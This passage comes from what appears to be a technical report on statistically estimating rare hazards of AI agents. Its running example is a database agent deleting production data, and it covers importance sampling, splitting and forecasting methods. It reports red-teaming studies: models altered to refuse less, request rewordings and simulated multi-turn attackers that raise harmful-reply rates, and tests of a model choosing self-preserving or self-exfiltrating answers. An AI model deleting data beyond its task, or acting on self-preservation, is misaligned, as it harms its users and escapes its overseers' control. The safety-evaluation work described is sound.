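where $E_Q$ is the average over the proposal's runs. After 1,000 runs of the toy chain, the standard error is 46% of the true probability with ordinary sampling and 8% with the crude proposal. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 times as many runs to match it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this variance into two parts. If a share $r$ of the proposal's runs are hazardous, then

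$$\frac{n\,\text{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the weights among hazardous runs, divided by the square of their mean. The first term is large when hazards are still scarce under the proposal, and the second when hazardous runs have very unequal weights. For the crude proposal the terms are 4.0 and 2.2. Pushing an agent harder towards the hazard shrinks the first term but often increases the second.

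Both terms vanish for the ideal proposal, which produces only hazardous traces, in the same proportions as the original agent:

$$Q^*(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)\,H(\tau)}{p}$$

Every run then has weight exactly $p$, so a single run is enough to determine $p$. In the toy chain, the shortest fatal path has probability 0.001 originally and $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$ under the ideal proposal, so its weight is $0.001/0.21 = 1/210$. But filling in that column of the table requires knowing the deletion probability from every state, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

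A chain fitted to logs can help even if it is inaccurate. It gives an approximate hazard probability for each state, which an analyst could use to decide which states to steer the real agent toward. The weights correct for the choice of proposal, so errors in the chain would make the estimate noisier without shifting its average.

### A route the proposal misses

An importance sampling estimate can be right on average but wrong nearly every time. Suppose the database agent deletes production in two ways. It uses an overly broad token after a credential mismatch with probability 0.0001, and it mistakes a production table for a test table with probability 0.0009, so the true hazard probability is 0.001. An analyst who has read about PocketOS builds a proposal under which the agent misuses the token in half of its runs, each with weight 0.0002. The proposal also inadvertently makes the agent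 100 times less likely to confuse the tables.

In an experiment of 1,000 runs under this proposal, the agent has a 99.1% chance of never confusing the tables. The estimate is then about 0.0001 with a standard error of only 3%, although the true value is ten times as high. In the other 0.9% of experiments, a single run with weight 100 usually raises the estimate to about 0.1, a hundred times the true value. The estimate is correct on average because these rare overestimates offset the common underestimates.

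The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. If 990 runs have weight 0.5 and 10 have weight 50, the effective sample size is about 39 out of 1,000. This is useful for detecting uneven weights, but it only covers runs that occurred. In the example with two routes, the roughly 500 hazardous runs all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is a perfect 500. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed effective sample size can stay high however badly a proposal neglects routes it hasn't sampled.

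With ordinary sampling, a Clopper–Pearson interval is valid whatever routes lead to the hazard. An interval computed from the spread of importance weights isn't guaranteed to be valid, so it doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical model checking.

### The cross-entropy method

An analyst usually chooses the proposal from a family, such as versions of the agent altered to different degrees. The cross-entropy method looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. It starts with any proposal that sometimes produces the hazard, and repeats two steps:

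1. Run the current proposal and record the weight of each hazardous run.
2. Choose the settings $\phi$ that make those runs most probable, counting each in proportion to its weight. In symbols, maximise $\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,H(\tau_i)\log Q_\phi(\tau_i)$.

When the settings stop changing, the analyst estimates the hazard probability from fresh runs. In the toy chain, step 2 is just counting the moves in the hazardous runs, and with enough runs, one round gives the ideal proposal.

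The method cannot fit a proposal if the first round contains no hazards. Engineers get round this by scoring how close each run came to failure. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, simulated a system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive while its sensors drift. The score combined the aircraft's height above the ground with its margin from a stall. In each round they fitted the proposal to the worst fifth of the runs, so later rounds came gradually closer to a crash.

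A database agent has no quantity like altitude to track its distance from a hazard, so a run that has not yet deleted anything may give little sign of how close it came. Yang and colleagues tried the classical method on language models, scoring each text by the probability the model assigned to a target word. After 300 rounds, a word with probability 0.000011 appeared once in 64,000 samples, about as often as before. Their own method trains the proposal on a substitute for the hazard that changes smoothly, but uses the hazard's exact definition for the final count. For a deletion, they suggest using the probability that the agent issues a delete command, whether or not it has permission to carry it out. This substitute would include many failed attempts, which waste runs but do no other harm. It would be a bad choice if the agent could also destroy records without a delete command, for example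 by overwriting them, because the proposal would miss that way of losing data.

### Weights for a workflow

A run of the database agent alternates between text that the model writes, $x_t$, and responses from the tools and the engineer, $o_t$. With $k_t$ for everything that happened before step $t$, the probability of a whole trace is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t P_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid k_t)\;P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid k_t, x_t)$$

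The proposal has the same form with a different model. If the environment responds to the same history with the same probabilities in both cases, the environment terms cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid k_t)}{Q_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid k_t)}$$

Each factor is a product of ratios, one for every token the model wrote, including any reasoning the user never sees. The analyst doesn't need to know how likely a query is to time out or an engineer is to type "yes", which helps because nobody could write those probabilities down. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for conversations with a simulated user but reports tests only on single replies.

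The cancellation can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, if the altered model runs more slowly, passwords may expire more often during its runs, and the weights would not account for the difference.

An analyst can also leave the model unchanged and sample its tasks differently. In an earlier example, the agent deleted production in 2% of tasks with a credential mismatch and never otherwise, and 1% of tasks had a mismatch. If the analyst raises that share to half, each mismatch task gets weight $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and each other task gets weight $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. Deletions then occur in 1% of runs instead of 0.02%, all with the same weight, and the experiment needs about one-fiftieth as many runs. This method looks like the easiest form of importance sampling to use on a real workflow, because it requires only a good estimate of how common mismatches are in practice and no token probabilities.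 *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) similarly uses the cross-entropy method to concentrate sampling on the inputs where a language model is most likely to fail.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier applied importance sampling to random inputs. They used very small language models, with one to four layers and deterministic output, and estimated how often a random prompt would make the model produce a chosen token next. They used about 4 billion samples per model and type of prompt to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did better than both ordinary sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal activations.

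Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling has to find examples of the rare output, which may be impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random. Importance sampling would fail in the same way on an agent that deletes production only when it sees a secret phrase. They also acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long chains of text or interaction with the world, neither of which they tested.

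### Long runs

Because the weight is a product over tokens, small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation $s$. Over $L$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance $s^2L$ and is approximately normal. For weights with this distribution, the effective sample size as a share of the runs is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{(E_Q[w])^2}{E_Q[w^2]} = e^{-s^2 L}$$

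With $s = 0.05$, the proposal typically changes the probability of a token it writes by only about 5%. That is enough to ruin a long run:

| Tokens written by the model | Effective share of runs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 88% |
| 200 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |

An agent that writes 400 tokens at each of 50 steps produces 20,000 tokens, the length in the last row of the table. Half of its weights would be below about $10^{-11}$, and the average would depend on runs too rare to appear in practice. A hazard probability estimated from 1,000 runs would typically be thousands of times too low. Keeping an effective share of 10% at this length would require an $s$ of about 0.011.

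Real ratios aren't independent, and a low effective share over all runs is tolerable if the hazardous runs have similar weights. In training, Yang and colleagues targeted an effective share of only 0.5% over all runs until hazards became common, then 10% among the hazardous runs. But random variation at every token affects hazardous runs as much as harmless ones, so the best protection is to change fewer tokens.

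Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original model. One is mixing, which draws each token from a blend of the altered model and the original. The proposal can then produce everything the original can. If the blend is half original, the ratio of a token's probability under the original to its probability under the proposal can't exceed 2. But the weight of a whole output is the product of these ratios, so its upper limit doubles with every token and reaches about a million after 20.

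Mixing whole runs gives a much better limit on the weights. The analyst flips a coin before each run to decide which model to use, and takes the average of the two models' trace probabilities as $Q$. No weight can then exceed 2, however long the run. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* mixes its proposal with the original distribution of inputs for the same reason. In the example with two routes, this removes the extreme overestimates, but there is still a 63% chance that 1,000 runs include no confused tables. The evidence against an unexpected route comes mainly from the 500 or so runs of the original agent, and if none of those is hazardous, the analyst can rule out only probabilities above 0.006.

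The other technique is to switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios exactly 1. If the altered model writes only the first 20 tokens of a 2,000-token reply, the effective share rises from 0.7% to 95%. The technique suits chat models because a reply that begins by agreeing to a harmful request will probably go on to fulfil it.

The action that determines whether a hazard occurs may come thirty steps into a workflow. The proposal distribution can depend on the history, so an analyst could sample from the altered model only for the first few tokens after a credential error and from the original model everywhere else. This would keep the importance weights manageable. It wouldn't suppress routes to the hazard that involve no error, but it wouldn't make them easier to find either. Nobody seems to have tested this on an agent.

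### Harmful replies from chat models

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested how well the method works on single replies, using 313 harmful requests from an existing test set and five open models with safety training. They first sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests with randomness turned off, but with normal sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply among the 10,000. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

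Angell and colleagues then built proposal distributions by altering each model so that it refused less often, and chose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 samples per request, the importance-sampling estimates mostly agreed with the 10,000-sample counts. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and can estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples.

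The comparison can't check estimates much smaller than that. If the probability of a harmful reply is 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 replies contains one on average, but 37% of such samples contain none, and the researchers left out requests with no harmful replies. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. Such an estimate could be accurate, or it could be too low because the proposal missed the main route to a harmful reply.

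Their results on wording matter more for testing agents. They had another language model rephrase each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past the safeguards. Rephrasing often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 0.19 under the most harmful of the 25 wordings. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. Of 100 requests to Phi-4, 5 produced a harmful reply within 100 samples in their original wording, and 31 did in their worst rewording.

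A precise estimate for one wording of "delete the old test accounts" may therefore be a poor guide to the next engineer's version. The analyst should vary the wording from run to run, just as the tasks are varied. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the worst case among untested requests, which belongs in the later discussion of deployment.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

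Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, in shorter texts. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce an event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion.

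In most of the tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers chose such events because they could find the true probabilities with little computation. In each ordinary sample, they added up the token's probability at every position until it first appeared, so even samples without the token contributed to the estimate. A million samples were enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within a few percent. The same method might work for an agent whose hazard is one short command, unless most of the risk comes from situations the agent rarely meets.

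For GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token texts, the researchers required estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Their method needed about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including training, it took 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of an estimated 25 days. For events this rare, it reduced computation by an average of more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy target.

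With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check whether an agent narrowly meets a probability limit.

The method reduced computation much less for events that required three particular words. The largest reduction was 35-fold if the words had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold if any order would do. Allowing any order creates more routes to the event, and the proposal has to cover them all. For events more common than about one in 10,000, the method took more computation than ordinary sampling because of the training. Training one proposal took 38,400 sampled texts. If an agent needed as many training runs, training alone would take more than the 29,956 clean runs that bound a hazard's probability below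 0.0001.

All of these events were properties of generated text. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an agent that deletes a production database, but no model in their experiments used a tool or received a response from an environment, and the longest output was 50 tokens.

Coding failures are closer to what agents do. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures how often models write insecure code after being trained to avoid it. In one test, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. The researchers made failures common again by using the changes that training had made to the model's token probabilities. They then estimated the trained model's failure rate in two ways from the same batch of about 1,000 runs,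 once by importance sampling and once by extrapolating back to the trained model.

Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of values from direct sampling, for probabilities as low as about one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions, which failed in only one way. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and importance sampling sometimes made large errors on them because the proposal distribution didn't reproduce all of those ways. Extrapolation avoided these large errors. Deleting a database is surely more like the whole-function case, since an agent can do it with many different commands and for many different reasons.

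### What access the analyst needs

Changing only the tasks or the tools' failure rates works with any agent the analyst can run. Changing the model requires the probability of every token under both the original and the altered model, so the analyst must be able to compute how likely the original was to write the altered model's text. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and some hide the model's reasoning, which also contributes to the importance weight. Angell and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues' methods also alter the inside of the model, so they need access to its parameters. Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs full token probabilities from the model both before and after its safety training.

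A company that rents a model for its database agent is therefore mostly limited to changing tasks and tools, while the model's developer could use the whole method. The developer would still have to compute the probabilities carefully. If the token probabilities computed by the scoring software differ from those used to generate the text by a random 1% per token, the weight of a 20,000-token run will typically be off by a factor of about four.

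A proposal also depends on the definition of the hazard. If the analyst later decides that any change to production is hazardous, the old runs may contain hardly any examples of the new hazard. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by drawing every token from the original model and copying the partly written replies that seem most likely to lead to the rare event, a form of importance splitting.

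## Rare hazards: importance splitting

Importance splitting estimates a rare probability without altering the agent. The analyst divides the route to the hazard into stages, saves every run that reaches a stage, and starts many new runs from the saved points. Because the original model generates all of the text, the analyst needs neither importance weights nor token probabilities. A company that rents a closed model can therefore use the method, but it must be able to save the agent partway through a task and resume from that point.

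### Four stages to a deletion

Suppose the database agent usually deletes production records in four stages. It gets write access to production, targets a production table, skips the backup and issues the delete command. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent 1,000 times from the start, with a new task each time. Stop and save each run when the agent gets write access. Let the others continue until they end or reach the horizon.
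2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved points, and save those in which the agent targets a production table.
3. Do the same for skipping the backup, and again for issuing the delete command.
4. Multiply the four fractions of runs that succeeded.

If a tenth of the runs succeed at each stage, the estimated hazard probability is $0.1^4$, or 0.0001. With $n$ runs per stage and success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the relative error is approximately

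$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}}$$

This gives a relative error of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.9/100}$, or about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 full runs to reach the same error, while splitting needs 4,000 partial runs. At Bhardwaj's price of \$5 to \$15 per run, splitting would cost at most \$20,000 to \$60,000, and ordinary sampling \$1.4 million to \$4.2 million.

The advantage of splitting over ordinary sampling grows as the hazard gets rarer. A hazard with a probability of one in a million would take six such stages, and 6,000 partial runs would give an error of 23%. Ordinary sampling would need 18.5 million runs for the same error. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) notes that the relative variance grows with $\log(1/p)$ under splitting but with $1/p$ under ordinary sampling.

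These figures are idealised. They assume that the stages are independent and that every run saved at a stage has the same chance of reaching the next one. The stages also need to be of similar difficulty. The table divides 4,000 runs equally among the stages, for a hazard with probability 0.0001:

| Success probability of each stage | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (ordinary sampling) | 158% |
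| 0.01, 0.01 | 31% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.22, six times | 18% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0008 | 112% |

Going from four stages to six makes almost no difference, but one very hard stage removes most of the benefit of splitting. In the last row, there is a 45% chance that no run gets through the final stage, which would make the estimate zero.

### Fixed effort, RESTART and adaptive levels

The procedure above is called fixed effort because each stage gets a fixed number of runs. Its compute use is easy to plan, but each stage has to finish before the next can start.

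RESTART copies a run as soon as it enters a new stage. If the analyst splits each run into ten at each of the first three stages, every deletion at the end counts as one thousandth of a deletion. A run can also fall back to an earlier stage, for example if the engineer revokes the write access. The extra copies made at the later stage then end, and only one run continues. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes this as merging the split runs.

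The number of copies has to match how hard it is to reach the next stage. If a tenth of runs reach each next stage, splitting each of those into ten keeps the total number of runs steady. Splitting each into twenty would double the total at every stage, and splitting each into five would halve it. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues suggests keeping the expected number of runs steady.

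Adaptive splitting chooses the stages during the experiment, using a score that measures how close a run is to the hazard. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) scores each run by the highest value it reached. The analyst might drop the lowest-scoring 90% of runs and replace them with copies of the rest, restarted from the point where they first passed the cut-off score. Each round then multiplies the estimate of the hazard's probability by 0.1, and the rounds continue until the cut-off reaches the hazard.

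This would work poorly with only four stages to score, because hundreds of runs would tie. The basic proof that the estimate is right on average assumes a continuous score, as Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They also found that the algorithm never stops if the hazard is impossible, so they stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

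### Restarting an agent halfway

The language model is the easiest part of the agent to restart, because it needs only the transcript so far. However, an outside analyst may be unable to save the model's hidden reasoning if the provider withholds it.

The environment is harder to snapshot. A snapshot has to include the files, both databases, the agent's credentials and any background jobs. A virtual machine can save everything inside it, but it can't rewind an outside service or unsend an email, so the analyst needs simulated services that can return to an earlier state. If one copy revokes a token and the next copy starts without that token, the second run no longer comes from the right distribution. The four-stage example needs about 300 snapshots, 100 for each of the first three stages.

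Replaying the recorded actions in a fresh environment can replace a snapshot only if the tools respond identically each time.

After the restart, the copies need fresh randomness. If the model's randomness is off, or software reuses cached replies, ten copies of a run may all do the same thing, and 1,000 runs provide only as much information as 100. Randomness in the environment matters too. If the agent's password expires at a random moment in the first hour, and the simulator picks that moment at the start, every copy of a run will lose access at the same time. This doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the copies more alike. For a run saved after 20 minutes with a working password, the simulator could instead pick a new expiry time from the remaining 40 minutes. Dengler and colleagues redraw the timers in reliability models this way.

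### A score that rises before the hazard

Splitting helps only if something observable changes before the hazard occurs. The ideal score for an unfinished run is the probability of the hazard from the run's current state. This probability is unknown in advance, as is the ideal proposal in importance sampling.

Even the ideal score may not rise gradually. In the toy chain from the first section, the deletion probability is 1/210 from "working" and 1/70 from "error", and the next move can be the deletion. Using "error" as an intermediate stage would reduce the runs needed by only about a third. The PocketOS agent deleted everything with a single call, so a stage defined just before that call might have helped little. Earlier events, such as finding the broad access token, would probably make better stages.

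Statistical model checkers can derive a score automatically from a written-out model. They search backwards from the hazard and count the fewest moves needed to reach it from each state. An analyst could do the same with a chain fitted to the database agent's logs. As with importance sampling, errors in the chain wouldn't bias the estimate.

Counting moves ignores time, which can matter a great deal. The 2026 taxonomy includes the example of a system with mains electricity and a backup supply, which fails only if the backup fails before the mains. On the shortest route to failure, the backup fails twice, each time after close to its minimum lifetime of 9.8 time units, while the mains lasts almost its maximum of 20. Two states with the same working parts can therefore be at very different distances from failure. In a 2025 paper, Dengler and colleagues included the limits on each timer in the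 backward search and built a prototype in the Modest Toolset, a collection of model-checking programs.

That score depended on the timer values a run had already drawn, so a high score required a lucky combination. The 2026 version uses the best values the timers could still take. It also stops runs that can no longer reach the target before the deadline. Dengler and colleagues report substantially more accurate estimates on fault trees and a queueing network. But if the timers have no upper limit, the new score equals the one that ignores time.

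An analyst could use the deadline rule with the database agent. If getting write access and using it together take at least two steps, the analyst can stop any run that has one step left and no access.

### How splitting goes wrong

A run can skip stages. For example, a single command can delete records from a production table without a backup, so the program has to count that run as having passed all the stages in between. If it only detects stages in the expected order, it will miss the deletion.

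Correct counting makes the estimate right on average, but splitting doesn't make unexpected routes such as the shortcut any easier to observe. Suppose the agent deletes production with probability 0.0001 by going through the four stages and with probability 0.0009 by running an old clean-up script at the start, so the true total is 0.001. There is a 41% chance that none of the 1,000 first-stage runs uses the script, and the estimate will then be about 0.0001. Splitting still does better than importance sampling did in the example with two routes, where the altered agent avoided the second route and missed it 99% of the time, because splitting never makes a route less likely than it is for the original agent.

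Copies of the same run can also be too similar. Suppose the agent misreads its task at the start in one run in 10,000, and deletes production in all of those runs and no others. Other runs often get write access but use it harmlessly. In 90% of experiments, none of the 1,000 first-stage runs contains the misreading, and the estimate is zero. In most of the rest, exactly one run contains it, and about ten copies of that run enter the second stage. All of them delete production, so the estimate is about 0.001, which is ten times too high. Under the formula for idealised stages, the relative error would be only 33%.

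Two checks would reveal this problem. The analyst can count how many different first-stage runs the deletions descend from, which here is one. The analyst can also repeat the whole experiment independently, perhaps ten times, and base the confidence interval on the spread of the results. Ten repetitions take ten times as much computation, but they also improve the final estimate, although all of them can still miss the same very rare route.

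Yang and colleagues tried a related method on ten rare words. At each step, it copied the partial texts most likely to lead to the target word. This caused crowding, with most of the copies coming from a few beginnings, and the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary sampling.

A bad score makes crowding worse. For example, a score that counts delete commands would favour runs in which the agent is clearing out staging. Adaptive splitting might then discard runs with fewer deletions in which the agent has just opened production. The estimate would still be right on average, but most experiments would give too low a result.

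### Neural networks and driving systems

Researchers have used adaptive splitting on neural networks since at least 2018, when Webb and colleagues estimated how often random inputs make a network break a rule. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so restarting from an exact copy would achieve nothing. They made small random changes to each copied input and rejected any change that took it below the current level.

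One test checked 500 rules for a small neural network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the rules could be broken. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none for the other 328. Ordinary sampling missed eight of the rarest violations, even with 10 billion inputs per rule. Splitting usually took about three seconds per rule, compared with about three minutes for ordinary sampling.

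Norden and colleagues combined adaptive splitting with importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on simulated highways. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) also uses adaptive splitting, among other methods, to test a learned driving policy.

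Driving suits splitting well because the time to collision falls smoothly as a crash approaches. Norden and colleagues also didn't need snapshots, since they varied the traffic scenario and ran each simulation from the beginning. They warn that splitting can find only the kinds of failure that its samples and random changes happen to reach.

### Rare text from language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of importance splitting on runs of a tool-using agent. The closest experiments involve short texts, single tokens or recorded conversations.

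Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method related to splitting. Their method cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. This rule favours rare texts to a known degree, so researchers can recover the original probabilities. Like splitting, the method needs only the model's outputs.

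Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and estimated how often its 100-token texts were very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with the same number. They thought the estimates in the far tail were probably of the right order of magnitude but might change substantially with longer sampling.

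The method did worse when Yang and colleagues used it to estimate how often five particular words appeared. It gave reasonable estimates for the two most common words but never produced the other three, whose probabilities were below one in 500,000. Yang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and didn't tune it for each word, so this may not be its best performance. Dorman and colleagues say a property that is nearly always absent needs a smoother substitute score. For the database agent, the method would also need a snapshot at every step where it might cut a run.

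*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies adaptive splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The method was tested on Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often random prompts make a very small model produce a chosen token. The score was how far the token was ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. The method beat or roughly matched the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

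Parulekar and Liu's method samples activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so its results depend on how good the fit is, as with a fitted Markov chain. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it lacks splitting's main advantage for companies that rent a model.

### Learned stages in SCARCE

In *SCARCE* (June 2026), Wang, Dong and colleagues try to do without hand-made scores. The user supplies labelled examples of failures and normal cases, and a neural network turns each into a list of numbers. A simple geometric rule then scores new cases by how close they are to the failures. Each stage keeps the highest-scoring cases, typically the top 10%.

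The first test of SCARCE estimated how often random changes to each of 100 images of handwritten digits would make a classifier misread it. A million random changes per image gave an average probability of 0.00403. The five best versions of SCARCE gave between 0.00402 and 0.00403, whereas a standard splitting method gave 0.0096. But SCARCE used 660,000 to 715,000 samples per image, only about a third fewer than the million used to check it.

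The second test estimated how often a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, would give harmful replies if a small share of its users were attackers. Another language model played the attackers and rewrote its requests over up to 20 turns. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the replies and supplied the internal numbers used to score them. The data covered 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, and 40,320 recorded turns. SCARCE worked from these recordings and didn't restart any conversations.

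For attacker shares from 0.1% to 10%, the best scoring rule's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% figure is not a reliable measure of the true error. The scoring rule that carried over from the digit test was off by 57%. On a different style of attack, the best rule was off by about 42%. Recalibrating it with labelled examples of that attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

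This test doesn't really need splitting. The researchers assume that ordinary users cause a negligible number of harmful replies, so the overall rate is the attackers' success rate multiplied by their share of users. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and ordinary sampling can measure such rates to within 10% using a few hundred to 2,000 conversations. The harder problem is measuring the rate among ordinary users, which may not be negligible. If 0.1% of users are attackers who succeed 10% of the time, a failure rate of one in 10,000 among everyone else would double the total.

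SCARCE's guarantee also limits only how much the failure probability is overestimated, while safety requires a limit on underestimation. If the estimates at each stage aren't too high on average, then with 95% probability the running estimate stays below 20 times the true value, even if the analyst stops early. An estimate of zero always satisfies this guarantee, however dangerous the system is. An appendix calls the estimate "a statistically valid upper bound" on the failure probability, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

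The first trial of splitting on a tool-using agent should probably use a hazard common enough to check by ordinary sampling. If the agent deletes a test database in about 1% of runs, 10,000 ordinary runs will give that rate to within about 20%. The analyst could then see whether splitting gives the same answer from fewer runs, and whether repeated experiments vary as much as the formula predicts.

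## From a test probability to risk in deployment

Testing estimates the probability of a hazard for one version of the language model, with one set of instructions, tools and permissions, one mix of tasks and one simulated environment. If the database agent deletes the production database in 0.001% of its test runs, the company still has to work out how many deletions to expect when real customers use the agent, and how wrong that forecast could be.

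Software engineers had this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that people speak of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system fails at very different rates at different sites, and nobody knew how to use the failure rate at one site to predict the rate at another.

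In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long replies to artificially generated prompts. The probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, so the researchers present these probabilities as reference figures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

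### A million runs a day

If each run has hazard probability $p$, then $n$ runs produce $np$ hazards on average. If the runs are also independent, the chance of at least one hazard is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.00001$ and a million independent runs a day, the company should expect an average of ten deletions a day, and the daily count will be between 4 and 17 on about 39 days in 40.

At this volume, even 29,956 clean test runs, enough to bound the probability of a deletion below 0.0001, are compatible with almost 100 deletions a day. Reducing the upper bound to one deletion a day would take about 3 million clean runs, which would cost \$15 million to \$45 million at Bhardwaj's prices.

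### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast deployment risk from a much smaller test. The method uses each prompt's probability $p_i$ of producing the behaviour, which is informative even if no test reply was harmful.

The method converts each probability to a score,

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

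and looks at the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the high end:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in $n$ scores above the point where $S = 1/n$, so the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts is

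$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

For example, suppose that one of the database agent's tasks in 100 has a deletion probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. On this scale, a tenfold increase in the number of tasks reduces $-\ln p$ by a third, and continuing the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of tasks | Deletion probability of the riskiest task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 (measured) |
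| 1,000 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and measured how often it chose the power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answer to multiple-choice questions. Self-exfiltration means copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked most of the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The table shows the typical error, as a factor, for their method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all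 the scores.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a set keyword probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance that at least one reply in the deployment is the harmful sentence | 20 | 320 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 1.15 | 1.3 |

The average error was a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted any that contained the keyword. The average error in that experiment was a factor of about 1.5.

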